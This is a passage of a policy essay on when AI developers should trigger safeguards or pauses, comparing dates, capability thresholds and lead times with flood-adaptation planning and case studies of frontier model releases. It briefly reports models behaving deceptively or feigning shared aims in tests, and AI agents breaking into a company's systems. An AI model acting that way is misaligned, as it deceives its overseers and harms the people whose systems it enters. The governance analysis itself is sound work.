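Some people who would have supported a pause in 2023 accept much of this. They hoped a short pause would make later ones easier, even if it wasn't useful in itself, presumably because governments and companies would have paused once and learned how to check on each other. Flood authorities hold exercises for similar reasons. But the signatories asked for six months to write safety rules, and a rehearsal would need different terms that put less emphasis on length and more on verification. Amodei also has a commercial interest in concluding that his company was right not to stop. His point about research still seems sound to me for the models of early 2023, but it doesn't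 help a developer decide when a pause has become worthwhile.

### The case for setting a date

When a date sets off a safeguard, the developer does not have to measure whether a model gives an amateur "substantial" help with a weapon. Outsiders do not have to trust the developer's tests either, because they know when the safeguard is due and can ask to see it.

A date also lets people plan when to start. A security team can't plan its hiring if it knows only that it must be ready when a model crosses a threshold. Karnofsky suggests that the company forecast when its models will have the capability, "in N years", and schedule backwards from there. He quotes Anthropic as saying it had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing its next safeguards in time for the models that needed them. So a company that takes a capability threshold seriously will set dates internally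 anyway, and the drafter has to decide whether to publish them.

Developers may also reinterpret a threshold as they approach it. The Federation of American Scientists gave the example of "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse," a phrase from Anthropic's first policy. Safeguards are expensive, so a developer has a reason to prefer a reading under which its model has not reached the threshold. A date is much harder to reinterpret.

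A proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments" develops this worry. Suppose developers had promised in 2020 to pause if a model ever behaved deceptively or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things, or come close. According to the proposal, developers should act as though they had made the promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the developers have put them in place.

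Nobody made that promise, and anyone choosing conditions in hindsight can choose ones that have already come true. A developer drafting in 2020 might have insisted on a narrower condition, such as deception that persists after retraining. The exercise is still useful because it shows how a behaviour that would have sounded alarming in 2020 may first appear in a weak form, in an artificial test, so that people are used to it by the time a stronger form appears. A drafter can make this less likely by describing in the commitment a few concrete test results that would count as crossing the threshold.

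Developers can move dates too, but anyone can see when a company postpones a published deadline. Few people would notice if it lowered its estimate of a model's abilities in a long technical report. I think this is the best argument for dates, though it depends on the company keeping the old date on the record.

The one serious fault of a date is that it can be too late or too early. If the capability arrives before the date, the developer can keep its promise and still have no safeguard in place when the danger begins. If the capability arrives after the date or never, the developer has paid for a safeguard before needing it or without ever needing it.

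A third possible trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer knows this figure before training starts, and a regulator can estimate it from outside. The Federation of American Scientists proposed using an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, taken from an American executive order of October 2023, to decide which developers should have a framework. But computation is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. The Federation expected the threshold to need adjusting. Computation works better for deciding which developers a rule covers than for deciding when a safeguard is due.

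### Dates in Anthropic's roadmap

Capability triggers have not fully replaced dates, even in Anthropic's documents, where one would most expect them to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and weakened the company's promise to pause, has a section on a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a public list of goals, most of them with target dates. Anthropic calls it a "forcing function", meaning that a published goal helps get many departments to work on the same thing at once.

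The table lists the main dated goals in security, safeguards and alignment, with their status on 19 October 2026. It draws on the roadmap and on Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals the company has completed or changed.

| Goal | First target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April |
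| Study how key work could run under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check training and behaviour against the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October |
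| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep and analyse records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a large set of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

This is a respectable record, and an outsider can follow it more easily than most decisions about capability thresholds. The best example is the jailbreak goal, which had a date and a measurable standard. Anthropic met the standard nearly three months early. It compared its automated system with bug bounties, in which it pays outsiders to find flaws, using eight questions and three generations of its filters for biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other.

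Other goals were vaguer. Anthropic says it broadly achieved the substantive part of its study of extreme security, but gave less attention to the physical controls in the original goal. It retired the constitution goal after testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely running one of the checks because that check had found nothing its other reviews missed. These decisions may be sensible, but they show that a date is easy to check only if the task is also easy to check. Setting a date for "world-class security" makes the trigger clear but leaves room to interpret what counts as meeting the safeguard.

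The dates aren't binding either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows these policies closely, complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic calls the roadmap's contents "public goals" and does not commit to them. Anthropic says the roadmap may change, but that it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because the company failed to meet it.

The roadmap's dates come from a forecast of a capability. Anthropic thinks it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have accomplished most of the roadmap's goals by then. In DAPP's terms, early 2027 is the start of the range for the sell-by date of today's protections.

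In DAPP, though, planners change such a date when their estimate of the condition changes, as the Environment Agency did for the upstream Thames defences. Anthropic moved its May deadline to September mainly so that the same people could work on its broader security goal. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Neither reason was that Anthropic expected the dangerous capability to arrive later. The new date may still have been the better choice, but the log does not show how much extra risk, if any, Anthropic accepted by moving it.

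The roadmap still includes capability triggers as well as dates. Anthropic says it will extend its existing protections to more uses if it finds that its models could significantly help expert-backed teams make far more destructive chemical or biological weapons. So, at least in company policies, capability thresholds replaced dates as the reason to restrict a model, though companies still use dates to organise preparation.

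Legislators have also used both dates and capabilities to set off safeguards. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models have duties that apply from set dates, whether or not a model has shown a dangerous capability. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for such developers borrow more from the companies' frameworks. Some members of the United States Congress, including Senator Bernie Sanders, have proposed a moratorium on building data centres that would not depend on a capability test.

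### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the United States government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. Mowshowitz supported the request and stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted mechanisms for later use and were not calling for a slowdown at the time. In an adaptive plan, building these mechanisms would be a preparatory action, which keeps an option open without setting the conditions for using it.

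The timing was partly due to the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities.

In September Amodei went further and wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought the risk would fall greatly if this gave researchers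 "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if the researchers used that time well.

The open letter's six months would have run from a day in March 2023, but Amodei's year or two has no starting date. It is the gap between when models would otherwise reach critical capabilities and when they would reach them at a slower pace. Nobody can observe that gap, because only one of the two dates will ever happen. The delay therefore works as an aim but not as a term in a commitment. A commitment meant to achieve it would have to limit something measurable, such as how much more capable each new model may be than the last.

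Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had already suggested limiting the speed of progress. A developer would estimate how fast it could improve its models while staying safe with its present processes, and promise not to go faster unless keeping to that limit would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This "speed limit" is based on the rate of progress rather than a date or a capability threshold, and flood planners have no equivalent. It would give a developer more time between thresholds, but only if people could agree on a measure of progress, which is at least as hard as agreeing on a measure of one dangerous skill.

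The September proposal had a mixed reception. Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public.

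On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer with a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build its successors, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Another principle would let regulators block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei leaves the values of these thresholds to the agency.

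A capability triggers the waiting period, which ends after 60 days. It is easy to check whether a developer waited long enough, but harder to check when the wait should start, because someone has to decide when a model is "much more capable" than the last one. The developer could also do nothing for the 60 days and then carry on, unless the agency stepped in. A stricter version would require both a wait of at least 60 days and a named safeguard. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own models, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

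Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether he would want a pause that included everyone, since the worry about authoritarian states is only a reason not to stop alone. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders want to go much further than pacing. Their bill, reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Such a ban avoids the question of when to stop, but regulators would still need a capability threshold to decide which systems are superintelligent.

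The table shows what would start and end each of these restrictions.

| Proposal | What starts the restriction | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing further: it begins at once | At least six months pass |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | A model outruns the safeguards it requires | The safeguards are ready |
| Conditional treaty, November 2024 | Safety institutes judge that loss of control is too close | A developer shows that its model's risk is very low |
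| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | A developer has a much more capable model | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if an agency says so |
| Casar and Sanders bill, 2026 | The ban becomes law | Nothing |

### "At this capability or by this date, whichever comes first"

A commitment can also combine the two triggers. For example, a developer might promise to protect its model weights against well-funded criminal groups from 1 January 2028 or from when a model reaches a stated level of skill at cyberattacks, whichever comes first.

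If the model reaches that level in 2027 and the tests detect it, the capability trigger applies and the date no longer matters. If the tests miss it, the date limits how long the weights stay poorly protected. If the capability arrives in 2030, the developer has paid for two years of security it did not yet need, and if it never arrives, the developer keeps paying until someone changes the rule. The date therefore protects against tests that miss the capability, but it doesn't help if they miss it long before the date.

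Some simple arithmetic shows how to choose the date. Let *c* be the yearly cost of the safeguard and *h* the expected yearly loss it would prevent if a dangerous model existed without anyone having noticed. Let *p* be the probability that such a model exists. The safeguard is worth having before the tests call for it once

*p* × *h* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*h*.

As an invented example, suppose the safeguard costs $20 million a year and would prevent an expected loss of $2 billion a year. Then *c*/*h* is 1 percent, and the date should fall when the chance of an undetected dangerous model reaches 1 percent. The date should be earlier if the safeguard is cheaper or the tests are less reliable. The calculation assumes that the safeguard works fully and that someone can put a price on the harm, so it is better for comparing safeguards than for picking an exact date.

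Under deep uncertainty, however, people disagree about *p*. Someone who expects the capability next year will want an early date. A sceptic may think *p* will never reach 1 percent and refuse any date. Adding a date reopens the argument about timelines that the capability trigger let both sides avoid. This is the main drawback of the mixed rule, and probably a reason developers have kept dates out of their commitments and put them in documents they can revise more freely.

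One way round this is to attach different actions to the two triggers. The date would be the deadline for work that is fairly cheap, takes a long time and is useful even if the sceptic is right. Better records of who has handled the model weights would qualify, since ordinary thieves want the weights too. More efficient water use played a similar part in the IJsselmeer plan. The developer would take measures a sceptic would resent, such as withholding a model from the public, only once the capability appeared.

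Alternatively, the date could shift the burden of proof to the developer. The safeguard would apply before the date only if tests showed that the capability was near, and after it unless the developer could show that the capability was still far off. Several companies in effect accepted that burden for biological weapons in 2025. With a date in the rule, a developer would know in advance when it needed better tests. A sceptic who is confident in the tests should find this easier to accept than a fixed deadline.

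The rule also has to specify how the date can change, or the developer will be free to postpone it whenever it is inconvenient. In DAPP, Haasnoot and colleagues treat dates as estimates derived from conditions, which suggests that a developer should move the date only if its forecast of the capability has moved. It should publish both dates and the evidence for the change, and the team that would otherwise miss the deadline should not make the decision. If the developer just needs more time, it should say so and delay the model as well. Bringing a date forward needs less scrutiny because outsiders lose little if a developer is early.

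Anthropic's roadmap shows what difference the mixed rule could make. It sets a target date of 1 July 2027 for a large set of security improvements, but Anthropic thinks highly automated research could arrive in early 2027. The improvements are not on its list of what it expects to have finished by then. If the early forecast is right, Anthropic could meet its July deadline and still finish the improvements months too late. Under a rule of "1 July 2027 or when a model can automate the work of a top research team, whichever comes first", the security work would be due when the capability arrived.

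## Placing the trigger early enough

If a safeguard must be ready when a capability arrives, the developer has to start building it earlier. The commitment therefore needs two thresholds on the same capability scale, one where the current safeguards stop being adequate and a lower one where work on the next safeguards begins. The developer can add a still lower threshold as a signal to get ready. Many frontier safety frameworks have only one capability threshold.

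### Signal, trigger and threshold

The town with the sea dike has separate marks at 50 centimetres, 60 centimetres and one metre on its harbour gauge. When a framework gives only one threshold, a reader can't always tell which mark it corresponds to. Suppose a company reports that its new model has not reached the threshold for biological weapons. If the threshold is a trigger, the company will still have time to build stronger safeguards after a model reaches it. If it marks the point where ordinary safeguards fail, the next model might need protections that nobody has started building.

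In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which covers the models' tests and safeguards, Anthropic described a checkpoint for automated AI research that comes before a higher threshold. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software engineering tasks without help. By then, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which is meant to stop most attackers short of a determined state from stealing a model's weights. It required that standard only at the higher threshold, where a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

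The checkpoint is a trigger in DAPP's sense, and it comes in the right order. Judging whether it came early enough would require knowing how long the security work takes and how quickly models progress from eight-hour tasks to a researcher's whole job.

### What a stated objective would add

A planner has to know where the threshold is before placing a trigger. In DAPP, the tipping point follows from the objective, such as limiting water shortages at the IJsselmeer to one in ten years. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds by judgement, asking experts what level of help with a weapon would be alarming and using their answer as the threshold.

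Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how *risk thresholds* could replace that judgement. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

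Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI companies first choose a risk threshold and then build a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm. Companies can use the risk model to identify the capability at which risk would exceed the risk threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That capability becomes the capability threshold. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

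Suppose, for example, that a regulator decides a model may raise the annual chance of a catastrophic biological attack by at most 1 in 1,000. If ten people a year would make a serious attempt with the model's help, the model may raise each person's chance of success by only about 1 in 10,000. Karnofsky's suggested tripwire, a chance of success above 10 percent, would then be about a thousand times too high. If there would be only one serious attempt a century, 10 percent is exactly right. Two experts may therefore agree about the model and the acceptable risk but disagree about the tripwire, only because they expect different numbers of people to try.

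The main objection to risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues concede. They add that a limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and that someone has to make unwelcome choices about how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should count. But a company that fixes its limit in advance will find it harder to justify accepting a higher risk once a model is ready. It can also compare its spending on different dangers.

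They advise letting risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining them, and making most decisions by capability. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit. Their advice seems about right for a drafter too. Even a rough objective would show which assumptions the capability threshold depends on, and a later reviewer could then move the threshold when one of them changed.

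### The lead-time rule

Once the threshold is fixed, the position of the trigger depends on three delays. A model may pass the trigger the day after a test, so the developer may not find out until the next one. The developer then needs time to interpret the result and decide. After that comes the lead time of the safeguard itself. When a model reaches the trigger, the time left before the threshold must therefore be at least

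testing interval + decision time + lead time.

Call this total *L*. In the invented town, the gap between trigger and threshold is 40 centimetres. If the sea rises by no more than two centimetres a year, the gap allows the twenty years the barrier needs but leaves no time for the council to debate. A cautious town would either lower the trigger or finish the debate when it receives the signal.

The sea rises by roughly similar amounts from year to year, but many measures of AI capability have grown by repeated doubling. If a measure doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in *L* days. For a threshold *T*, the trigger must be no higher than

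*T* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes. Suppose a developer had set a threshold at 16 hours that month, and *L* was 180 days: 60 between tests, 30 to decide and 90 to build the safeguard.

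| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in 180 days | Latest trigger for a 16-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9 times | 8.5 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times | 6.2 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 times | 3.9 hours |

The choice of trend would have determined whether the developer had to act. The longest horizon in METR's table was about 5.3 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer with that model would already have passed the trigger based on the trend since 2024, but could have waited under either of the longer trends. METR's measurement was also uncertain, ranging from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. The upper end is above all three triggers, so a developer that wanted to be confident of acting in time would have started work whichever trend it believed.

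Uncertainty about the trend also affects where the trigger should be. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the trigger anywhere from 5.0 to 7.4 hours. The choice of tests matters too. For the period since 2024, METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, which would put the trigger at 5.1 hours instead of 3.9. A developer that changes its tests should recalculate the trigger and check that the threshold still describes the same ability.

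A longer delay requires a much lower trigger. If the safeguard took nine months to build instead of three, *L* would be about a year. On the trend since 2024, the trigger for a 16-hour threshold would then be below one hour, a level that models in METR's table had passed long before, so the developer would have to start building at once. A developer that built the safeguard in advance and only had to switch it on could cut *L* to 90 days and set the trigger at about eight hours.

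The lead time also differs between companies. In his 2025 talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, noted that some companies reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One person had told him that such a company might have to halt its research and put its whole team on security. Painter also thinks commitments help shorten the lead time, because managers hire security staff sooner when they see that security could hold up their next model.

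The example uses task length as a stand-in for a dangerous capability because task length has a published growth rate. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and research, and a model that can do 16 hours of such work is not dangerous for that reason alone. For skill at advising on weapons, a developer would have to estimate the growth rate from a few generations of its own models, so it should leave a wider margin.

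The rule also assumes smooth growth, but models arrive one release at a time. On METR's older tasks, the horizon rose from 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 289 for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of 2.4. Suppose a developer trusts the long trend and sets its trigger at 8.5 hours. If its current model manages eight hours and the next improves by the same factor, the new model will manage about 19, passing the trigger and the threshold together and leaving the developer no warning. No trigger can prevent this if the jump is large enough. Tests partway through training make the steps smaller, but if they fail to catch the jump, the developer still has to hold the model back until the safeguard is ready.

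Forecasts give limited protection too. A METR researcher predicted progress in software engineering for 2026 and a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, called the forecast "much too conservative". If someone who works with these measurements every day can be wrong that quickly, a developer should probably plan with the fastest recent trend it finds credible. That will sometimes mean building a safeguard early, at a cost the developer can estimate beforehand.

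### Early, late and false alarms on the coast

Flood planners have studied the drawbacks of a cautious trigger. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018) set signals and triggers for six places on the New Zealand coast. They counted storm tides, the high water when a storm surge adds to the tide. They did not use the average sea level because it varies from year to year and people suffer from the extremes.

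The researchers wanted to avoid a large increase in serious floods, so they estimated when the water level that now has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year would occur five times in ten years. They used smaller storm tides as warnings because these become more frequent sooner. The dates are medians across all six sites and several sea-level scenarios, and mark the start of the ten-year period.

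| Point | Present chance of the water level in a year | Reached when it occurs | Median start | Confidence that it precedes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 18% | 5 times in 10 years | 2030 | 80% |
| Trigger | 5% | 5 times in 10 years | 2043 | 50% |
| Threshold | 1% | 5 times in 10 years | 2054 | n/a |

Confidence of 50 percent is low for a trigger that is supposed to start the work in time. The dates leave 11 years between the trigger and the threshold, but planners might not count the fifth storm tide until near the end of the trigger's ten years. Under the lead-time rule, this counts as a very long testing interval. A town that needed twenty years to build a barrier could be late even if it began at the signal. Stephens and colleagues chose their trigger by how likely it was to come before the threshold, so a town would still have to compare it with the lead time of whatever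 it planned to build.

False alarms are less likely at the trigger than at the signal. By a rough calculation, if the sea did not rise and storm tides occurred independently, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of the water reaching the signal's level five times in a given decade, and about a 1 in 5,000 chance of it reaching the trigger's level that often. It makes sense to accept more false alarms at the signal, because an occasional one does little harm if it only sets off planning, whereas a false trigger might start construction.

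Premature alarms were harder to avoid. Stephens and colleagues found it difficult to choose a warning that would almost certainly come before the threshold but not decades before it. They concluded that planners should also watch social and economic signs, such as whether people can still insure their homes. AI developers face the same trade-off, even on a shorter timescale.

The New Zealand settings also failed elsewhere. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, where tides matter much more than storms, the signal was already occurring and the threshold would follow too soon for an orderly response. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, where storm surges dominate, the threshold was unlikely to occur before 2200, although a single surge there can be devastating. Each type of coast was therefore given new values. At Cabo San Lucas, the trigger became ten occurrences in ten years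 of a water level that now has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. A developer that copies a rival's trigger without checking it against its own rate of progress and lead times could make a similar mistake.

Planners can test a trigger before adopting it. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* proposes two plots for doing this and applies them to Dutch coastal defences. For each possible trigger value, one plot shows how often the trigger would give a false alarm (*significance*) and how often it would detect a real change (*power*). The other shows the unnecessary costs of acting too early and the avoidable damage from acting too late. A developer could similarly use results from its past models to check when each candidate trigger would have gone off and how much time would have remained.

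### Buffers in developers' frameworks

Developers know that their tests are imprecise, and several have put a margin below their thresholds. The margins differ in what they measure and in what the developer does on reaching them.

| Developer and danger | Lower mark | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons (2025) | Anthropic has not shown that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold | The full stronger safeguards |
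| Anthropic, automated research (2025) | 2-to-8-hour software tasks | Anthropic aims to have the stronger security nearly ready |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks (2026) | A model passes all three "canary" tests | OpenAI treats the model as High |
| Google, several dangers (2026) | Tracked capability levels | Google assesses models against them |

The first of these margins comes from the policy in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to apply the stronger standard if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was "sufficiently far" below it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. But "sufficiently far" doesn't specify a score or a number of months, so an outsider can't check whether the margin covers the lead time.

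Anthropic was more precise in its tests. For one set of virology tasks, a score below 50 percent counted as evidence that a model was safely under the threshold, and a score above 80 percent as evidence that it was over. Scores in between required further evaluation. The British nuclear limits have a similar middle zone, but they are expressed in deaths, so a reader can see what they protect.

OpenAI's canary tests work differently. OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced vulnerabilities, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose a test for each. As with the cheaper biology tests, failing one is good evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing all three doesn't settle whether the model has it.

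This is a sound way to avoid missing a dangerous model, provided the tests measure the right skills, but it does not ensure early warning. A model could pass the last canary test and reach the real threshold in the same release, and OpenAI would need its safeguards ready that day. Google's tracked levels have a related limitation, because Google defines them by a smaller harm, not by the time it needs to prepare for a larger one.

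A drafter would need to add the lead time to turn a buffer into a trigger. For example, the developer could commit to starting work on a safeguard when the upper end of its estimate for a model reaches a stated score. It could state that it chose this score to leave 180 days at the fastest recent rate of progress, and commit to recalculating the score after each major release. An outsider could then object to a particular number.

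### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models released with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic had already seen something close to a signal in an earlier model.

That model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic judged it far enough below the threshold for biological weapons, but saw improvement on some related tasks and expected later models to come close. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not tests had shown they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to need practice running them. That next model, Claude Opus 4, came out about three months later. If Anthropic had waited for its test results before starting work on the safeguards,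 it would have had to delay the release or break its policy.

In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent. That was 2.53 times as high. Anthropic's threat analysis had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the level of significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

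That was reasonable with such small groups. If the people without the model had scored 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. On the two virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 83 percent, above the upper mark, and 72 percent, in the middle zone. Experts who questioned the model over three days found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon.

Other evidence suggested that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. Opus 4 did better than experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the 27 set as the mark for concern, and no model could design DNA fragments that both worked and evaded screening. Anthropic said it did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

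The precaution took a lot of work. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Employees now needed a second person's approval to access the model's weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. About 5.2 percent of staff worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range anticipated in the standard, although some of them would have held those jobs anyway. Separate AI systems checked requests and answers for dangerous biology, which added what Anthropic called moderate computing costs. These systems also blocked some legitimate requests, so Anthropic set up exemptions for organisations it had vetted.

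Much of this would have been useful even if Opus 4 had turned out to be harmless. Better security protects a company's trade secrets, and Anthropic would probably have needed the filters for a later model. The waste would have been a few months of extra work and inconvenience, which seems worth it to avoid having to guess. The argument would be weaker for a safeguard that stopped most customers from using the model.

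### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with a High rating for biological risk. A model with that rating can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so. It explained in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the new one was slightly better. Several improvements that each look minor could together carry a model over the threshold, and a company that only checks whether each release is much more dangerous than the last could miss this. This is a good reason to compare a model with a fixed mark as well as with its predecessor. Anthropic had raised the same worry about one of its own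 biology tests, and called it a "frog-boiling effect".

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the agent performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on the dangerous-capability tests. The clearest gains came where it could search for and combine information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on finding obscure literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Virologists who tested it also found that it could handle several parts of a complex request at once. However, it still did worse than the median expert on a test of correcting laboratory protocols.

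The High rating required OpenAI to meet stricter standards for security and for preventing misuse. The LessWrong post describes this as the first time OpenAI had to depend on its safeguards, because the model's lack of ability was no longer enough on its own. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without waiting for definitive evidence.

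The burden also recurred when OpenAI took the same precaution in August for the reasoning version of GPT-5, again without definitive evidence, according to the *GPT-5* system card. By February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology, so a precaution adopted for one uncertain case had become standard. This may be correct, since later models were generally more capable, but a company that expects to reverse such a decision should say what evidence would be enough to do so.

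### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had described its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. The new model was the first to pass all three canary tests.

The evidence for a change was narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) attributes the earlier rating to a lack of consistency in GPT-5.2-Codex. The score on the test that OpenAI associates with consistency rose from 87 to 90 percent. The two models performed equally well on a set of professional hacking challenges, and some simulated attacks on whole networks remained unsolved. OpenAI could not be certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability, but under its own rule it could no longer exclude that possibility. A fixed trigger value will sometimes separate two nearly identical models, but this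 is better than letting the company reconsider the value each time.

OpenAI's precautions also restricted legitimate users. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and monitored automatically for suspicious activity. *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that these measures might affect developers and security professionals while OpenAI adjusted them. Security researchers could apply for more permissive access through an invitation-only programme. Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* reported that OpenAI also held back full API access at launch because customers could have used it to automate the model at scale. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to help defenders.

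These restrictions may have delayed some useful security work, and they would not have affected an attacker who found another capable model. But OpenAI gained experience with the safeguards before it was sure they were needed. Astra reached the next threshold, Critical, 208 days after GPT-5.3-Codex came out. A safeguard with a total delay of 180 days would have been ready with four weeks to spare if work had begun on the day of that release. If OpenAI had waited for proof that a model was High, it would have had less time to prepare for Critical.

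## Preparing more than one response to each threshold

A developer that starts work on a safeguard early can still find that it doesn't work, or doesn't suit the model that has reached the threshold. Under the usual commitment, the developer must then stop, whereas planners who reach a transfer station on a DAPP map can choose from several other actions.

Haasnoot and colleagues illustrate this with an invented map. The current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and planners can then switch to any of four actions. Actions A and D would each meet the targets for the next 100 years in every climate scenario. B would last only about five years, after which the planners would have to choose again from the other three. C would last as long as A and D in every scenario but one. Choosing C is a risk, but it may be reasonable if C is much cheaper. A scorecard beside the map compares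 the costs and effects of the nine possible routes.

All nine routes meet a minimum standard that the planners set beforehand, such as a flood-safety norm, so the planners can argue about costs without reopening the question of how much safety is enough. If one action proves impossible, perhaps because the ground won't support a storm barrier, they still have others.

### How much choice the frameworks contain

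Anthropic's earlier policy included only one response. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still had to have adequate safeguards or stop.

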